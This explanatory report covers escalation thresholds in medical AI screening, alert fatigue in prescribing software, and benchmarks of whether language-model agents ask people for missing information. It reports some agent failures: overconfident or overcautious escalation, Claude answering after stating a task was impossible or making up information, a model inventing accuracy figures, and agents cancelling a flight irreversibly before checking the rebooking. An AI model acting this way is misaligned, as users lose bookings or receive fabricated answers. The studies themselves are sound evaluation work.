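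The 0.20 threshold maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, though they don't recommend it. Because the data contain 131 scans without cancer for every scan with it, maximising that sum amounts to counting a missed cancer as 131 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist would finish 131 readings in less than three hours, and it is hard to imagine a screening programme openly equating a missed cancer with so little work.

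The same score can also mean different things for different patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* compared women who had previously had breast surgery with a reference group. Among scans the software rated elevated risk, radiologists found 136 cancers per 1,000 in the reference group and 48.5 per 1,000 in the surgery group. In the low-risk category, which matters most if the software clears scans alone, the rates were similar, at 0.6 and 0.7 per 1,000. However, the confidence interval for the surgery group extended to 4.1 per 1,000, so their risk could be several times higher.

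Some software rejects cases outside its intended use. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), the AI rejected 10.4% of the examinations it received. Its thresholds came from older scans at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the software before the study, but there was no time. At the setting used to look for additional cancers, it flagged 14.6% of scans, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or an update to the mammography machines' software could explain the difference.

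## Why do clinicians dismiss most alerts, and which designs get a response?

A well-chosen escalation threshold does little for a hospital if clinicians dismiss the cases the software escalates. Prescribing is a good place to study this because the software can record each alert and what the clinician did next.

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots. The antibiotic makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. The software finds the pair on its list of drug interactions and opens a window that interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, these windows describe the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can cancel the order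 or override the alert, which in some hospitals requires choosing a reason from a menu. Other alerts appear as a note beside the order, which the doctor can ignore without clicking anything.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override drug-interaction alerts at an average rate of 79.8%, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint covering 44 studies. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate varied much more, from 3.2% to over 90%, probably in part because some researchers applied stricter standards than others.

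Clinicians see a lot of alerts, and many are of little use. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* counted 1,799 alerts for 160 patients, or about 11 each. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Half of the alerts were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner. Some were false alarms because the software checked for interactions over too long a period, so a patient who had stopped one drug before starting the other might still trigger an alert. The software also did not use heart measurements that would have helped show whether a patient was at risk.

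### When an override is the right decision

An override shows only that the doctor went ahead with the order. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those answers were true, doctors followed the alert's advice in about 60% of overrides. But choosing a reason is also a quick way to close the alert, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that answers such as "Will monitor" reveal little about why clinicians override alerts.

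A log of clicks is not enough to judge whether an override was appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers assessed 496 overrides from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals and considered 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The researchers sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, so the share of appropriate overrides could be quite different elsewhere.

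The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are overriding the right alerts. For example, two doctors might each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 matter. The first acts on those 20 and overrides the other 80. The second acts on 20 at random, which will include about four that matter, so she misses about 16. Both have an override rate of 80%, but only the second is putting patients at risk.

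### Measuring alert fatigue

The second doctor may have alert fatigue, which means responding less and less to alerts, even relevant ones, because there are too many or because too few matter. Researchers often mention fatigue but seldom say how to detect it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, a stated test for whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than how clinicians respond. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

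Ray and colleagues recommend identifying alert fatigue by looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By this standard, the second doctor would have alert fatigue if she used to act on 18 of her 20 important alerts and now acts on four. The measure makes sense, but it takes a lot of work because somebody has to keep checking which alerts mattered.

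The remedy also depends on why clinicians override alerts. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. General fatigue would more likely have produced similar override rates for every type of alert. The clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. In that case, the hospital should make the alerts show severity more clearly. Showing fewer alerts might not help and could remove some that matter.

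A rising override rate could mean that clinicians have become less attentive or that the software is producing more irrelevant alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where clinicians overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, and either cause could explain the increase.

### An overdose that passed every check

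In 2013 a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a boy 39 pills of the antibiotic Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) at once when the correct dose was one, according to UCSF (2015). The ophthalmology magazine EyeWorld explains that the ordering software applied its default unit for children under 40 kg, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, instead of milligrams. This multiplied the dose by the boy's weight, turning one tablet into 38½. An alert appeared after the admitting doctor signed the order, but she had dozens of unfinished tasks and assumed it was another irrelevant one.

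According to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter from a book by the UCSF doctor Robert Wachter, the hospital also required a pharmacist to approve every order for a child. The order got past this check as well. A robot in the pharmacy then correctly dispensed the 38½ tablets that the order specified. The blog Rough Type quotes the pharmacist as saying that technicians just sorted the robot's packages by location, and that the hospital had eliminated a step that a pharmacist used to perform at this stage.

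The nurse suspected a mistake. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. The scan relied on the same wrong order, so it was not an independent check. Hours later, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

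The hospital's investigation found several causes besides alert fatigue. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists an overly complex ordering program, a busy pharmacy, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning the computer. Fewer alerts alone might therefore not have prevented the 38-fold overdose. But a doctor would be less likely to mistake an alert about such an overdose for a trivial one if serious and trivial alerts looked different or required different responses.

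### Severity tiers

A hospital can sort its alerts by severity and make the serious ones harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a three-tier system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The system's rules flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
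|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The 96.9% mostly reflects the software's ability to block prescriptions. At the mandatory level, doctors had to revise a prescription before they could issue it, whether or not they agreed with the alert. Responses to the warnings are better evidence of whether doctors agreed, because they could keep the original prescription, though some may have revised it just to avoid writing a reason.

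The hospital stopped 67.8% of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Tang and colleagues left the tier out of their statistical model "to avoid tautology", so the model cannot show whether doctors disagreed with the alerts about diagnoses or the hospital had made most of those alerts reminders.

One rule, on the dose of a nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11, also had a large influence on the results. Pharmacists revised it in April 2024. Over the year, the system stopped 15,113 prescriptions because of the spray's dose, or 37% of all those it stopped. Reminders and mandatory alerts together stopped only 3,838, so warnings must have stopped most of the 15,113. A hospital with different rules may therefore get a response to far fewer than 54.2% of its warnings.

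To separate the effect of blocking from the content of the alerts, a hospital could randomly assign the same alert to different tiers.

### Hard stops

A trial in Philadelphia came close to doing this for a single drug interaction. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe testing, with colleagues, a nearly hard stop, an alert that blocks an order until the clinician takes a further step. It appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the same patient. To proceed, the clinician had to call the pharmacist or enter that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

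The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, while the comparable figure in the usual-practice group was 13.5%. The alert clearly changed what clinicians ordered, but the difference may overstate its advantage over a phone call, because a pharmacist might take longer than 10 minutes to call.

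The response was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Fatigue could explain the decline, though the 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it only three or four times each on average. They may have been tired of alerts in general, or have learned how to bypass this one.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts received drugs they needed late or not at all. One patient waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, and a third waited three days for the antibiotic. The fourth was critically ill, and clinicians failed to prescribe the antibiotic as protection against infection. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had been so sure the alert would work that it originally questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

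The investigators monitored the delays but did not establish how much bleeding the alert prevented, so Strom and Schinnar could not determine whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A hard stop is easier to justify for an order that is almost never right, such as 38½ tablets of an antibiotic in one dose, than for the drug blocked in Philadelphia, which some patients urgently needed.

### Sending alerts to pharmacists

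A hospital can also ask pharmacists to review alerts that prescribers override. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 very severe alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, so the reviews changed about one override in 40.

Prescribers thus accepted most of the pharmacists' recommendations but overrode most of the software's alerts. The pharmacists had already filtered out 97% of the cases, which suggests that prescribers will respond when somebody removes the irrelevant alerts first. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that prescribers trust people more than software. Pharmacists have to read about 30 overrides for each recommendation, and they may miss problems themselves, which would make the overrides look more reasonable than they were.

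In Shanghai, a pharmacist could review a prescription after the doctor had given a reason for ignoring a warning. If no pharmacist was online, or the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the software let the prescription through. Pharmacists received only 1,384 prescriptions in the year, and 295 of these reviews timed out. They disapproved 220 of the 1,089 they answered in time, and doctors rejected the pharmacist's decision in 60 of those cases.

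About 18% of the prescriptions sent to a pharmacist were stopped, compared with 3% of all prescriptions for which doctors gave a reason. The pharmacists may well have made a difference, although the hospital did not randomly choose which prescriptions they saw. Thirty seconds is also very little time to look into a patient's history.

Pharmacists can become used to alerts too. Zhao, Schneider and Decker (2026) note in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts in an Ambulatory Pharmacy* that pharmacists also override some alerts out of habit.

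### Suppressing repeated alerts

Another way to reduce the number of alerts is to stop repeating them. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied 2,361 alerts at Sanford Health, an American health system. The alerts appeared when a clinician ordered ibuprofen or a similar painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs.

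Clinicians accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients who had no earlier prescription for such a drug, 70.8% if the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% if it was more recent. Massmann and colleagues chose the 409-day cut-off from the same data, so the difference between the last two rates may be smaller elsewhere.

This looks more like a judgement about the patient than fatigue. A doctor may reasonably think that somebody who has taken ibuprofen for months without trouble can keep taking it. The number of alerts about a patient made no significant difference after adjustment for earlier prescriptions and other factors.

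Massmann and colleagues suggest adding a look-back period, so that a recent prescription would prevent the alert. This would remove many alerts that clinicians now override. But these painkillers can cause stomach bleeding when taken at high doses for a long time, so the change would also remove alerts for some patients whose risk is growing. The study measured what clinicians ordered, not what happened to the patients, so it cannot show how serious this problem is.

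### Green, yellow and red alerts in Kenya

The studies of severity tiers, pharmacist reviews and repeated alerts all measured clicks and orders. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which only five assessed clinical outcomes. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, are more informative because they also followed up patients.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies) to check the clinician's notes at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. This design resembles what some family doctors have asked for. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) describes doctors who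 wanted clear colour-coding of risk and thought that constant interruptions could endanger patients.

Penda needed several attempts to set the thresholds. In early tests, missing details in a patient's history caused too many red alerts, so Penda made that rule more lenient but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. Engineers also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another.

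*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

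Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated a sample of the visits. In visits after the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In first-month visits, that group made only about 4% fewer treatment errors, and the difference was not statistically significant. The coaching and technical improvements therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the colours.

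However, the physicians rated written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The ratings also show how much the colours meant.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
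|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A red alert was a useful warning, but a third of visits with a green tick for treatment still had a treatment error. The colours did not predict errors in decisions about medical tests.

Korom and colleagues also describe two deaths that the alerts might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the rollout when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda got answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

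*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed up almost all of its patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable drug. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

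The trial therefore did not show that the alerts helped patients, though it could easily have missed a modest benefit because it was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Unlike in the earlier rollout, Penda added no incentives to use the tool.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232, so in at least 484 cases they followed some or all of it and still made a decision that the panel considered unjustified. Counting any response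 as a success would give a rate of 77%, but that would include these cases.

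## Do language-model agents know when to ask a person?

Insurers and hospitals mostly write their conditions for escalation in advance, but a language-model agent often has to decide for itself whether to ask. Suppose a customer returns a gift to a shop where an agent handles refunds. The agent can refund the customer, refund the buyer or ask an employee, and the shop's instructions may not cover the choice. A good agent would recognize this gap, then weigh the risk of a mistake against the time an employee would spend answering.

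### When models choose to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this comparison. They used records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking and whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic. Each model first predicted the decision. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

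Most prompts included a figure for how accurate a prediction was likely to be. For a loan, the figure might be that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This showed how a model responds to a known chance of being right, regardless of what it would have estimated.

All eight models escalated less often as the prediction's accuracy rose, but they switched to acting at very different points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to estimate the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted escalation rate was still over half even when the prediction was certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

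The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these switching points is wrong in itself. But if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the cost formula gives a threshold of 75%. At that threshold, GPT-5-mini would act on many cases that it should escalate, and Llama would escalate many cases that it could have handled. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore greatly change its employees' workload unintentionally.

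The researchers also ran the test without the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had when the figure was 90%, they took its estimate to be 90%. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of comment.

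### What stating the costs changes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice, which was to escalate if the accuracy for that type of case was below 75% and to act if it was above.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
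| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen's choices improved only with both changes. More reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less often, so its choices were no better. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely.

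Further training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. With the original wording of the costs, the trained model chose correctly every time at six cost ratios from 2 to 50. It did so even for predictions about film ratings, which were not in its training data.

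When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% and a mistake costs as much as four reviews. Acting then costs 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 reviews on average, more than the one review that escalating costs, so the model should escalate. If it assumes an accuracy of 80%, it calculates 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 and acts. If a mistake costs as much as 50 reviews, the model escalates with either figure.

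The 84% therefore includes many easy choices. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to use a probability somebody gave it, but not to judge its own limits. A company could supply that probability, but only for types of case it has tested.

Newer agents are better calibrated, according to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, but their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they won't has followed different trends on different benchmarks. As with statistical models, this ability matters more than calibration for choosing what to escalate.

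### Tasks with missing information

An agent can also fail because it never notices that it lacks a fact. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this for Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each of 150 coding tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks.

About 42% of the gaps were missing facts. For example, one question asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, such as a question about countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The other 22% were contradictions, such as a request that asked for statistics on northern California schools but named schools in southern California.

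The agent could question a simulated colleague, a program that used another language model to compare each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question matched a gap, the program returned the exact answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so guessing would rarely be enough.

The Ask-F1 score measures the quality of an agent's questions. It combines precision, the share of questions that match a gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table applies it to three invented agents working on a task with four gaps.

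| Agent | Questions | Questions that match a gap | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3, each on a different gap | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| C | 50 | 4, each on a different gap | 8% | 100% | 15% |

The formula gives a low score to an agent that does badly on either measure, so agent C can't score well by asking about everything. But C is the only one of the three with all the information it needs to finish the task. Ask-F1 does not take into account how long it takes to answer a question or repair a faulty program. If each answer takes a colleague ten seconds and a repair would take a week, C may be the best agent to have.

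### How the models did in spring 2026

Trinh and colleagues also measured how often a model solved a task in at least one of three tries. They compared runs in which the model had to ask for missing information with runs in which it had all the information from the start.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Coding, full information | Coding, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
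| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table. In the text, the best results when the models could ask were 38% for database tasks and 12% for coding, compared with 86–91% and 64–88% with full information. Both sets of figures show that all four models did far worse when they had to find and fill the gaps themselves.

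These pass rates understate how well the models asked questions, because an agent can ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it will find all four in 14% of its tries, and in at least one of three tries 36% of the time. This rough calculation is close to Claude's actual 39%.

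The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of those questions matched a gap. In coding, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a familiar one. A missing definition in a company's database is easier to recognise.

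Claude sometimes gave an answer after stating that the task was impossible. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write in *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the same study, that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", in which a model pursued the wrong goal or made up information. The paper's appendix shows that this was nine of 20 failures on database tasks, in runs where Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, it recognised that it was stuck in eight of 20. The behaviour is worrying, but 20 failures are too few to tell how common it is.

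### The leaderboard in December 2026

Newer models do much better. These are some results from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, on 5 December 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
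| GPT 5.4 | 9.7 |

Scale Labs doesn't label the score, but it is almost certainly the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three tries. Nearly all the scores match a whole number of tasks out of about 300, such as 239 of 300 for Muse Wonder. GPT 5.4's score of 9.7 is close to the average of its two pass rates in the paper (17.3% and 1.3%) and far below its Ask-F1 scores of 32% and 36%.

The text beside the leaderboard still reports the spring result, in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 24% of the tasks, but the leaderboard now lists that model at 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has risen from about 20% to 35%, while GPT 5.4 has hardly changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the differences, so it is safer to compare only scores on the current leaderboard. On that leaderboard, the best score from Anthropic's Claude models has doubled, from 38% for Opus 4.6 to 77% for Fable 5.2.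 The margins of error are about 4 to 6 points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but the rise is far too large to be chance.

The newer models must be finding more of the gaps in their instructions. Better programming alone can't explain their higher scores, because the earlier models already solved most of the tasks when they had full information. The newer models still do worse than they do with complete instructions. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark from which HiL-Bench's coding tasks came. The same model scores 57% on HiL-Bench. The comparison is loose, since half of HiL-Bench is database work and the model ran in different software, but differences in programming difficulty probably explain little of such a large difference in scores.

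A company that runs an agent once per task should also expect a lower success rate than the leaderboard shows. If Muse Wonder were equally likely to solve every task, a score of 80% in three tries would mean about 41% in a single try. If it solved the same tasks on every try, the single-try rate would also be 80%. The true rate is probably between the two. The leaderboard's score also doesn't show how many unnecessary questions the model asked.

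### Telling agents to ask

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Most models on the leaderboard run in a harness called SWE-agent and are told to ask a knowledgeable colleague about anything they cannot find out themselves. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tried HiL-Bench tasks in coding products, first with the products' normal instructions and then with instructions that encouraged asking.

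With the normal settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT 5.5 solved 7% of the tasks in at least one of three tries, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3%. The same two models score about 40% on the leaderboard. The two tests may not have used exactly the same tasks, but the difference suggests that a product's settings can suppress much of a model's ability to ask. Some of the products discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

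The researchers then gave the agents a separate tool for asking and told them they had to ask and would fail the task otherwise. Codex asked 4.7 questions per run, up from 0.5, and its success rate rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run and reached 12%. It responded better to a different change. The original instructions let it skip a question if it could find the answer in the existing code, and it often did. In the new instructions, the researchers told it that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". Its highest success rate with any set of instructions was 15%.

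Such instructions suit HiL-Bench better than they would suit most workplaces. Every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, and the annotators made sure that the existing code does not contain the answers, so telling the agent to ask is always right. In ordinary work, many tasks have no important gap, and an agent told not to rely on the existing code will ask colleagues things it could have looked up. A company could test for this by including tasks that need no questions and counting the questions the agent asks on them.

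### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task repeatedly, and training makes the behaviour that earns higher rewards more likely. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it gained up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

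In the earlier example, agent A would earn 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45 points. Agent B would earn 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and agent C would lose 2.4 points because of its 46 useless questions. An agent that asked nothing would get zero.

Under these rewards, finding a new gap in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 points for the question and another 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. A company whose experts are expensive might want a higher threshold, which it could set by increasing the penalty.

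Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. They report that its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks, and that its pass rates rose too. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve. Its improvement on the other kind of task supports this, but some of that improvement may have a simpler explanation. Every training task contained several gaps, so the model could have learned to keep asking until it had found a few. Testing it on tasks without gaps would help distinguish the two explanations. The test set also had only thirty tasks, and Scale AI has a commercial interest in showing that more training data would solve the problem.

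Including clear requests in training is one way to avoid teaching a model always to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to be useful. Their training method uses two rewards. The first depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so it teaches the model when to ask. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. If a customer asks when the shop closes, "Which branch?" would get a higher second reward than "Could you tell me more?", because the reply to the first makes the right closing time much easier to predict.

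### Telling clear tasks from doubtful ones

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces to test agents. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should finish the task. The other task differs in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction between two records, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

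An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets zero, while one that acted at random half the time would get 25% of the pairs right, since it would have a 50% chance on each version.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at solving tasks were not reliably better at holding back. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were from spring 2026, so today's models may well do better, as they do on HiL-Bench. Language models created everything in the simulated workplaces, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed.

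Some agents recognised the problem only after taking an irreversible action. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some models cancelled the booking, found no suitable seat and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Their final message was accurate, but the user no longer had a flight. Liu and colleagues also checked which actions the agent had taken, because this could have passed as a sensible refusal in a test based only on the message.

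A company can prevent this particular mistake without improving the model's judgement by programming the booking tool to refuse a cancellation until the agent has reserved a replacement.

### Asking early or late

An agent that asked all its questions at the start would also have saved the traveller's booking, but agents often can't identify the gaps until they have begun to work. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases. It asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. For example, the question about quick pit stops looks complete until the agent finds that the database records only how long each stop took.

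GPT models in SWE-agent tend to ask early, while Claude models explore more before asking. Models also asked in very different ways in LHAW, a set of 285 tasks with missing information, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

Waiting to ask can waste work even when nothing irreversible happens, because the agent may spend hours on a task that somebody then has to redo. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds this to the cost formula. The theory concerns a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, but the same calculation applies to a human reviewer. In the earlier example of the insurer with imperfect reviewers, a mistake cost 100 and the threshold was 92%. If finishing the task alone would cost the agent another 4 in computing time, the threshold rises to 96%. It falls back towards 92% as the agent nears the end of the task, because there is less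 work left to save.

This version of the rule compares only two options, handing over now and finishing alone. An agent can also work a little longer and decide later, when it may have a better idea of whether it will succeed. Shaikh's full rule accounts for this, but it still depends on a reliable estimate of success, because an agent that is wrongly confident will keep working even if the threshold is well calculated.

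### Real colleagues and planted gaps

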